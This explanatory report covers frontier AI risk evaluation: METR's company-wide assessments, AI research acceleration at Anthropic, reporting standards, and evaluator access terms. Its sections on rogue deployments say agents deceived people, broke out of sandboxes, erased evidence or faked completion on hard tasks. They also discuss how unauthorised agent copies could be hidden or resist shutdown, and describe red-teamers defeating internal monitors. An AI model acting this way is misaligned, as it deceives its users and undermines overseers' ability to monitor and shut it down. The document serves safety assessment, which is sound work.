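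Its main reason is that a model can be dangerous before its release. Developers use new models internally, where agents may have access to the company's code and computers and to the training of the next model. An evaluation at launch comes too late to prevent harm from that use. It also misses models that are never launched. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discussed two models that the company had no plans to release.

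Much of the relevant information also concerns the company more than any one model, including how many agents it runs, what they can access, who monitors them and how quickly its research is moving. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three lines of inquiry. Evaluators would study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether its training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. They would examine whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm. They would also estimate how much AI is accelerating the growth of capabilities.

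Periodic assessments could also be badly out of date before the next ones begin. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as in the November reports, they roughly triple in the six months between twice-yearly assessments. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing to an extra assessment whenever an internal model made a large jump in capability. Evaluating misuse risk at release also remains necessary, because that is when most potential misusers get access.

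### The Frontier Risk Report

METR first attempted a company-wide assessment in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how each company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote each company a private report before publishing a joint one.

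The pilot examined whether agents inside these companies could have started a rogue deployment, and how well it would have withstood attempts to find it and shut it down. METR organised the evidence under the headings of means, motive and opportunity.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. Part of the evidence came from MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which an agent recreates a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Starting a few unauthorised agents mostly takes software skill, but keeping them hidden from people who are looking for them depends on these weaker abilities.

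To study motive, METR collected incidents from system cards and companies' private reports, along with cases of cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox. Deceptiveness is how much the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying or erasing evidence. METR also considered what each company's training rewarded. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

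When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The motive is therefore more mundane than power-seeking. An agent might start unauthorised copies of itself simply to get more computing power for a difficult job. The incidents are weaker evidence about whether it would also resist attempts to shut those copies down.

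As for opportunity, the companies' safeguards varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behaviour. METR judged that it would have been very hard for the models of the time to disable or fool them.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected much more robust rogue deployments to become plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

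The second half of the conclusion sets an upper limit, which the tests of Mythos 5 could not do. METR based this limit on the agents' weaknesses and on facts about the companies, so it applies only to those companies in that month. It may no longer hold if a new model is better at stealth or a company monitors less closely.

The first half is harder to use because "plausibly" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and the right response may well differ between them. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the risk was similar at all of them.

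### Anthropic's pace of research

METR's next study covered a single company and mostly the third line of inquiry, acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, spent August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

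They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They stressed that this estimate was very uncertain, and a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The published case relies mainly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates from internal benchmark results. Since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

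When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation would weaken the finding considerably.

Anthropic had read the same index differently in the Mythos 5.1 system card on September 1, treating Mythos Preview as a one-time jump that raised the trend line without making it steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could support that view, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out.

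With only a year of data, it is easy to confuse a one-time jump with a faster pace. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year, a jump of 10 points would double the first year's growth, and so would a doubled pace. The two would diverge only in the second year, when the total gain would reach 30 points after a jump and 40 at the doubled pace. Evaluators who can't wait that long have to check whether the first year's gains came all at once or gradually, and unreleased models supply the missing data points. This is probably the best argument for looking inside a company, because the data that distinguish a jump from a faster pace were not public.

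### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A steeper line does not show why progress sped up. A company might also progress faster because it trains with more compute, hires more people or finds a better training method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic's late-2025 improvement came from large-scale reinforcement learning.

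If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. But the 80% figure is much harder to check than the 1.9, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution and most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

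In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out in three steps what the finding would imply for researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

1. Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times.
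2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold speed-up.

Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This agreement is weak evidence, because almost any figure from staff would have fallen within the range implied by METR's estimate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace becomes 2.6 to 25 for labour after the first two steps, assuming equal contributions. People are also poor judges of their own speed-up.

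Experiments can measure a speed-up more cleanly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast.

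Random assignment makes it less likely that the better researchers happened to get the better model. But the result covers only one task, with an easily measured outcome, and compares two AI models. It shows how much more one generation of models helped with this task than the previous one, but not how much faster people worked than they would have without AI.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own research, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's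 leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

These statements may be compatible. If older sources of progress are running out, AI can contribute a great deal while the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic similarly said in September that internal use of AI was a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress, but that there were no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. The speed-up at Google DeepMind may also have come after its October report, or the company may be behind Anthropic in using AI for research. An outside assessment of Google DeepMind, using the same methods as METR's study of Anthropic, would help to decide between these possibilities.

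### What the wider evidence is worth

Testing a model in isolation is a poor way to find out how quickly the company that built it is progressing. Two METR assessments from autumn 2026 allow a rough comparison between testing a model and studying the company. In early September, after ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and a good deal of information from Anthropic, METR suspected that the model's new skills were not enough to accelerate AI research drastically. Two months later, after eleven weeks at the company, it estimated that progress had doubled and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. A doubling may not count as "drastic", and METR had studied a newer model in between. But the acceleration it measured goes back to October 2025, so it was already well under way when METR tested Mythos 5.1.

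The wider evidence is worth having for that reason, but it takes a lot of work to collect. The Anthropic study took roughly half a year of one person's work, and nobody else can rerun it. Another team could repeat the speedrun on the same model to check the score. But if that team interviewed 15 other employees, or the same 15 in a different month, and got a different answer, it couldn't tell whether the difference came from a change in the company, the choice of people or its own judgement.

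It is also less exact. A range of 1.3 to 3 runs from a modest improvement to three years' progress in one year, and a developer preparing safeguards would plan very differently for the two ends. Anthropic's indicators also lag, and the company acknowledged in September that it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration.

METR's dependence on Anthropic is the most serious drawback. Anthropic chose which records to share, and METR did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models. It is also unclear which way a company would want to bias the result, because a developer that wants to release a model has reason to play down acceleration, while one preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is, may want to be known for its speed.

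Evaluators can make these assessments easier to check by choosing the main measures in advance, reusing them in every round and recording testable forecasts. METR has already forecast that, within months of its first report, rogue deployments would become much harder to stop. Its planned second round could test this forecast.

Public tests are also still useful for checking what companies report. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the effect should eventually appear in tests that outsiders run on its released models. METR's November time horizons, which cover models from several developers, showed no clear sign of acceleration, but one company's speed-up may not show in that trend yet, especially if it is most visible in unreleased models. If the time horizons of Anthropic's released models were still growing at the old rate a year from now, the estimate of a doubled pace would look doubtful.

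## What an evaluation report has to disclose

Most people who rely on an evaluation took no part in it and know only what the evaluator published. To judge the result, they need to know:

- which ability the evaluator tested and which threat it bears on
- the exact version of the model, its active safeguards, the scaffold and the tools
- the token budget and the number of attempts, or better still a capability curve
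- how skilled people did on the same tasks, and under what conditions
- how the evaluator counted refusals and cheating
- the statistical uncertainty
- what result would have changed the conclusion

Omitting a single detail from a report can change what a score means. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how it counted cheating. A reader who saw only one figure would have had no reason to suspect the other. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, pointed out that nobody has set clear rules for what counts as cheating.

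An evaluation report also has to list every version of the model that the developer tested, because readers otherwise can't check whether one was skipped. For example, the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* alleged that OpenAI had not tested GPT-5.4 Pro, the more expensive of two versions it released together.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these needs into a checklist of 28 criteria for developers' reports on their models. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, but they think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking or AI research.

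| Category (number of criteria) | Minimum | Full credit also requires, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The ability and the threat model; whether the score could be strong evidence either way; a sample question and answer | The scores that would rule the danger in or out, and whether the evaluators set them before the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers | Quality checks on the key; a statistic for agreement between graders |
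| Elicitation (3) | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and scaffold | Token or time limits; sampling settings; effort spent on getting past safeguards |
| Model performance (3) | Average or best score; uncertainty; results under other conditions, or a statement that there are none | Number of runs |
| Baseline (5) | Number, qualifications and scores of the human participants, with their time and resources; or a reason for having none, and another point of comparison | How the evaluators recruited and motivated the participants |
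| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its effect on the developer's decision; what would have changed it; likely gains in the next three to six months; time to consider the results before release; any disagreements | Whether the developer registered the decisive results in advance |

For each criterion, a report earns one point if it satisfies the criterion fully, half a point if it meets only the minimum requirements, and nothing otherwise. The first five categories apply to each test separately, and the last applies to the report as a whole. No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to tests graded by humans and others only to tests graded by an AI model.

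The information has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper, even if the report cites that paper. This rule is strict, but it lets readers find the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. They include half points to recognise a good-faith effort.

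Two of the requirements are especially useful for judging risk. The first is to state what a score could prove. On a hypothetical multiple-choice test where science undergraduates score 60%, a lower score would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skill, but a higher score would only be a reason to test further. The second is to state what would have changed the conclusion, ideally in a plan filed with an outside body before the test. Otherwise a developer can decide after seeing a high score that the test was never very important.

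STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. It also suits agent tests less well than question-and-answer tests. A report can get half a point for describing its elicitation without giving a token limit, and none of the 28 criteria deals with cheating. A version of STREAM for agents should require reports to state the token limit and address cheating.

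### Three developers' reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers graded each criterion independently. All three then settled disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

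The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. If each criterion is judged by the best example in any of the reports, the three companies together at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met 8. Each company could therefore improve a good deal by copying what the others already do.

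No report met even the minimum for the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in enough detail and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may worry about helping attackers, revealing commercially valuable methods or letting test questions leak into training data. Some also prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which makes it harder to state a decisive result in advance.

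Three cases show how these omissions affect a reader's judgement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. The experts took a harder version of one test, so that comparison favours the model. With the expert scores added, a chart of steady improvement on the previous model also showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed at about the level of experts.

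The second case is a virology test by SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a version that requires the model to find every correct choice, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may therefore have hidden progress between the two models. OpenAI could not have known which version SecureBio would recommend, because SecureBio published its method after the o3 report. But OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test, so this kind of change is not hard to explain.

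Anthropic's report included an evaluation that used 33 private questions about biological weapons, but it did not show a sample question. Readers therefore could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a procedure. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

These results reflect the industry's better reporting in spring 2025, because Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so they do not show how companies responded to it. The three graders had helped to write the standard, and they accept that others might grade some criteria differently.

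STREAM scores for 2026 system cards are hard to find, and broader measures are a poor substitute. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, but the index had also added indicators and companies. It found that companies usually disclose test results but say much less about their methods. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers. That grade partly measures how much a company tests rather than how well it describes the tests.

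The best recent data concern benchmarks in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 95.6% lacked the token limit. Both the developer and an outsider had results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

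Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the database does not draw on, so these figures may overstate how secretive developers are. But missing settings matter, because sources often disagree. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

### Who tested, and how long the result lasts

STREAM barely covers the people who carry out an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist with much more about them. It includes who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should state their justifications, assumptions and limitations for each item.

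Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, rating each item from 0 to 2, with 1 for minimal detail and 2 for thorough detail. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15). Scores varied even within one company, with Google DeepMind's four documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

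Canada's innovation department, ISED, published guidance for evaluators of every kind as part of a series by an international network of public bodies. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks them to state the purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. (If both models answered the same questions, evaluators can compare them question by question, which sometimes reveals a real difference even when the intervals overlap.)

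| Disclosure | STREAM | Audit Cards | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method, model tested, limitations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Conflicts of interest | Partly, for those who wrote or graded the test | Yes | Yes |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Yes | No | No |
| Likely gains in the next few months | Yes | No | No |
| Time between the results and the release | Yes | No | No |
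| What would make the result out of date | No | Yes | No |
| A way to submit corrections | No | Yes | No |
| Whether models' scores have bunched together near the top | No | No | Yes |

The items that appear on only one list are among the most useful. One is a statement of what would make a result out of date, such as further training or a new scaffold, so that readers know when to stop relying on the result. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined contained such a statement. STREAM's forecast of likely gains serves a similar purpose, but it can be wrong, whereas whether a model has had further training is a matter of fact.

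All three lists are mainly about individual evaluations. *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which METR published in June 2025, addresses the broader question of what information outsiders need to see risks at the frontier. *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious* argues that disclosure tied to public releases works badly when internal models are much more capable than released ones, so a system card could meet every criterion in the table and still leave out a developer's most dangerous model.

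METR's studies of whole companies collect some of this information, but there is no equivalent of STREAM for them. After its pilot with four developers, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### A bare claim rewritten

A claim such as "the model scored 35% and does not pose high risk" is hard to judge on its own, and real claims have been nearly as hard. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's published biology tests for o1-preview. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

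An adequate entry might look like the one below. The developer, the test and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A person with a biology degree seeks expert help with the laboratory work for a known pathogen |
| Relevance | The test covers finding faults in laboratory procedures. It does not cover obtaining materials or releasing the pathogen |
| Test | All 120 questions of a private set by outside virologists, who received a fixed fee; one redacted question of average difficulty in the annex |
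| Grading | An AI grader, which agreed with two biologists on 91% of 200 randomly chosen answers |
| Model | Same training as the released model up to the final safety stage, which was left out; content filters off |
| Elicitation | ReAct scaffold with web search; up to 2 million tokens per attempt; three weeks of work on prompts, using 30 separate questions |
| Result | 35% over five attempts per question (95% interval 28% to 42%); at least one correct answer on 51% of questions |
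| Refusals and cheating | No refusals; in four of 600 attempts the model found the answer key online, and these count as failures. Counting them as successes would give 36% |
| Other conditions | 29% without web search; 12% for the released version with its safeguards |
| People | 15 virologists scored 52% (interval 45% to 59%) and 20 biology graduates 24%, all with three hours, the internet and no AI |
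| Decision rule | Lodged with a government institute before the test: if the top of the model's interval is below 45%, the test counts as evidence against expert-level help |
| Conclusion | Below the line. Together with a study of novices in a laboratory, this supports a rating below "high risk" |
| Disagreement | One of six reviewers wanted the higher rating because the model beat the graduates. The head of safety considered this for nine days before the release |
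| Shelf life | Better scaffolds will probably add 5 to 10 points within six months. The developer will retest after three months or after any further training |

The entry supports a narrower conclusion than the bare claim, namely that the model falls short of expert-level help on one part of the work. The final rating also depends on another study, which a reader would want to see because a model that outperforms biology graduates could still be useful to one, even if it falls short of expert-level help.

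The entry also gives readers grounds to disagree with the developer, which the bare claim would not. If the forecast is right, the top of the interval will rise from 42% to between 47% and 52%, above the 45% line. The developer therefore expects its own evidence to stop supporting the rating within six months. Some readers might accept the promised retest, while others might want stronger safeguards from the first day.

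The 51% is close to the virologists' score, but someone misusing the model would get that benefit only if they could recognise the right answers. Publishing only that figure would have made the model look more dangerous than it was, and publishing only the 12% for the released version would have made it look much safer.

Evaluators already publish some of this detail. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio said it had tested two pre-release versions between April 2 and April 9, 2026, with biological content filters disabled. It also reported that the model beat all the expert scores on its knowledge tests and that results on its agent tasks were less conclusive. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to meet, so keeping a report short is a weak reason to leave a claim unsupported.

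### The costs of openness

Some details that would help readers would also help attackers. A question about modifying a pathogen may contain part of the method, and a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards will work for other people too. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, adds that reports can draw attention to kinds of misuse that people had not thought of. It proposes three tiers of disclosure to balance these risks against the benefits of openness.

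ISED also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. In the invented entry above, everything in the table could be public. The 120 questions and the prompts would go in a private annex for the government institute, and the developer would also see the attempts that exposed a weakness.

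A redacted sample question can still be informative. McCaslin and colleagues give an example that hides the pathogen, the genes and the procedure but shows that the model had to propose genetic targets, write out laboratory steps and explain how to check the result. They suggest that an independent body examine the details that even a redacted report can't include, and publish a statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, and they would learn very little from a statement that it "reviewed the evaluation", so the statement should specify what the body examined.

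Publishing a test can also make later scores overstate a model's ability, because the questions may end up in the training data and the model may have memorized the answers. Evaluators can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps them detect whether a model has trained on the test. They can also keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the public and private questions.

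The private part of a test has to be fairly large. Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 public questions and 50% on 100 private ones of equal difficulty. That gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With only ten private questions, the same gap could easily be due to chance. According to ISED, evaluators can substantially reduce contamination only by withholding a large share of a test, but it doesn't specify how much. Publishing a single sample question, as STREAM requires, carries much less risk.

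SecureBio keeps a set of questions that it shares with nobody, and reports only overall scores so that developers can't train their models to do better on particular tasks. But this also stops outsiders from finding the kind of scoring errors that Kirgis and colleagues found by reading individual transcripts. A trusted body with access to the transcripts could look for such errors without exposing the questions.

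Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*). They also promised to share more with trusted bodies, including their governments. A developer might reasonably use the exception to withhold its training data or an unusually good scaffold. But a competitor would probably gain little from the number of attempts, the confidence interval or the number of refusals, and readers often need these most.

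Openness could also discourage developers from looking for problems. A company that has to publish every alarming result can avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests or stopping elicitation early. STREAM doesn't prevent this, because its scores cover only the tests a report includes. A developer that ran ten tests and described the three most reassuring perfectly would score better than one that described all ten imperfectly.

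Private annexes don't solve this problem either, because they can't contain the results of tests that nobody ran. A better remedy is for the developer to give an outside body a list of its planned tests before testing starts, including the token budget and how much effort it will put into elicitation. In its final report, the developer would then account for each test on the list and explain publicly why it changed or dropped any of them. A developer could still choose an undemanding list to begin with.

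## Who may check the results, and what may be withheld

An outside evaluator can examine material that a developer won't publish and report its conclusions to the public. Readers then have to trust the evaluator. How much they can trust it depends on what the evaluator may see and for how long, who pays for the evaluation, what must stay confidential, whether the company can edit or block the report, and whether the evaluator may disclose that the company did so.

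### How the terms affect a report

METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 through an interface, which was long enough to run tests, but testing a model does not show who monitors the agents inside the company. Evaluators have learned more about this by working with the developers' own systems. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both. METR reported in October that nobody was monitoring OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

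Developers have a sound reason to limit this kind of access, because every outsider who knows a secret is another person who could leak it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to fully siloed. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

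If a company can rewrite an evaluator's conclusions, readers can't tell whose judgement they are reading. If it can only block publication, the published reports may be accurate, but readers can't infer anything from a missing one. Suppose an evaluator examines ten developers and finds serious problems at four, which then withdraw without any announcement. The public sees six reassuring reports, all of them true. If the evaluator could name every developer that started, readers would know to ask about the other four.

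A company's power to block publication can also affect the reports it doesn't block, because an evaluator may soften a finding to get it published. Outsiders can't observe this, so a company's restraint in using its veto is only partly reassuring.

Redaction is the hardest power to object to in principle, because some evidence would help attackers or competitors. The important questions are whether readers know that evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

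### METR's arrangements in 2026

The table compares four of METR's engagements, in the order METR carried them out.

| Engagement | What METR could see | The company's power over the text | What readers learned about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI), February to March | The best internal models, with unedited reasoning; non-public information on their use and monitoring | No approval of the public report, but each company could redact its own information or leave silently | Only those that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
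| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), June | The final model and a version without guardrails, with unedited reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | Review and approval | That OpenAI had the right of approval |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | That Anthropic had removed nothing from the review |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published in November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redaction of non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, with a description of what was missing |

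The terms did not improve steadily. OpenAI had more power over the text on Sol than any company had in the pilot behind the Frontier Risk Report a few months earlier. This is probably because a summary of a pre-release test deals with one company's unannounced product, in which that company's lawyers and press office have an obvious interest.

METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would use its approval right to check the text for confidential information, not for its conclusions about safety. METR also said that it made no changes it considered problematic, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

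Redactions can remove information that readers would want even when they leave a report's conclusions unchanged. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of the "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of these removals affected the conclusions. But OpenAI's answers to the checklist had made METR more confident in its results, and outsiders could not examine the exact wording.

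The pilot gave METR more control over its public report. The four companies received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response. However, any company could have left any time before approving the use of its information, without anyone being told. Readers therefore can't tell whether any other company began the pilot and withdrew.

The pilot's rule on redactions was also weak. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were therefore removed without any mark in the text. These unmarked removals may have made little difference to the main conclusion, that small rogue deployments were plausible, but they mattered more to readers trying to form their own opinion, who could not tell where the gaps were.

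By November METR had fixed this particular problem. The acceleration assessment follows an approach to risk assessment that METR published on October 14, 2026, which lets METR disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR disclosed both. It reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

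Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

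Anthropic's argument has some merit. If the evidence shows how to double the pace of AI research, publishing it could add to the risk METR was meant to measure. But the evidence is also very valuable commercially to Anthropic, which decided what to remove. A government institute with access to the unredacted text could check whether each removal served the stated purpose, without releasing the removed material.

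METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic gave it more access than it had expected, but the company could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it saw their benchmark scores but could not run its own tests to check how Anthropic had produced them.

A newer arrangement overlapped with the last two weeks of this study. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company equipment, a place to work and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according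 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that access is not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also writes its own risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and asks METR to review them. METR has to judge whether the conclusion is right and, separately, whether Anthropic's evidence supports it, which is a different task from testing a model. Several times, METR has agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence did not support it or only partly supported it.

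The practice began with a pilot in 2025, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so that METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and said its methods at the time would not hold up against a developer that was trying to game the review.

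METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, again from an unredacted copy. It summarised Anthropic's case and the redactions in the public version, and thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

The review of May 2026 was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It based much of its case on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". A single answer can matter in a survey that small. If 16 people are asked whether a model could replace them, and 15 answer and all say no, the company can report that everyone who answered said no, but not that all 16 did,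 because the missing answer could have been a yes.

METR's more serious objection was to the structure of the argument. Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could speed up research enough to be dangerous before it automated all of it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Relying on that later evidence was reasonable in May, but it does not justify Anthropic's decision to release the model in February without it.

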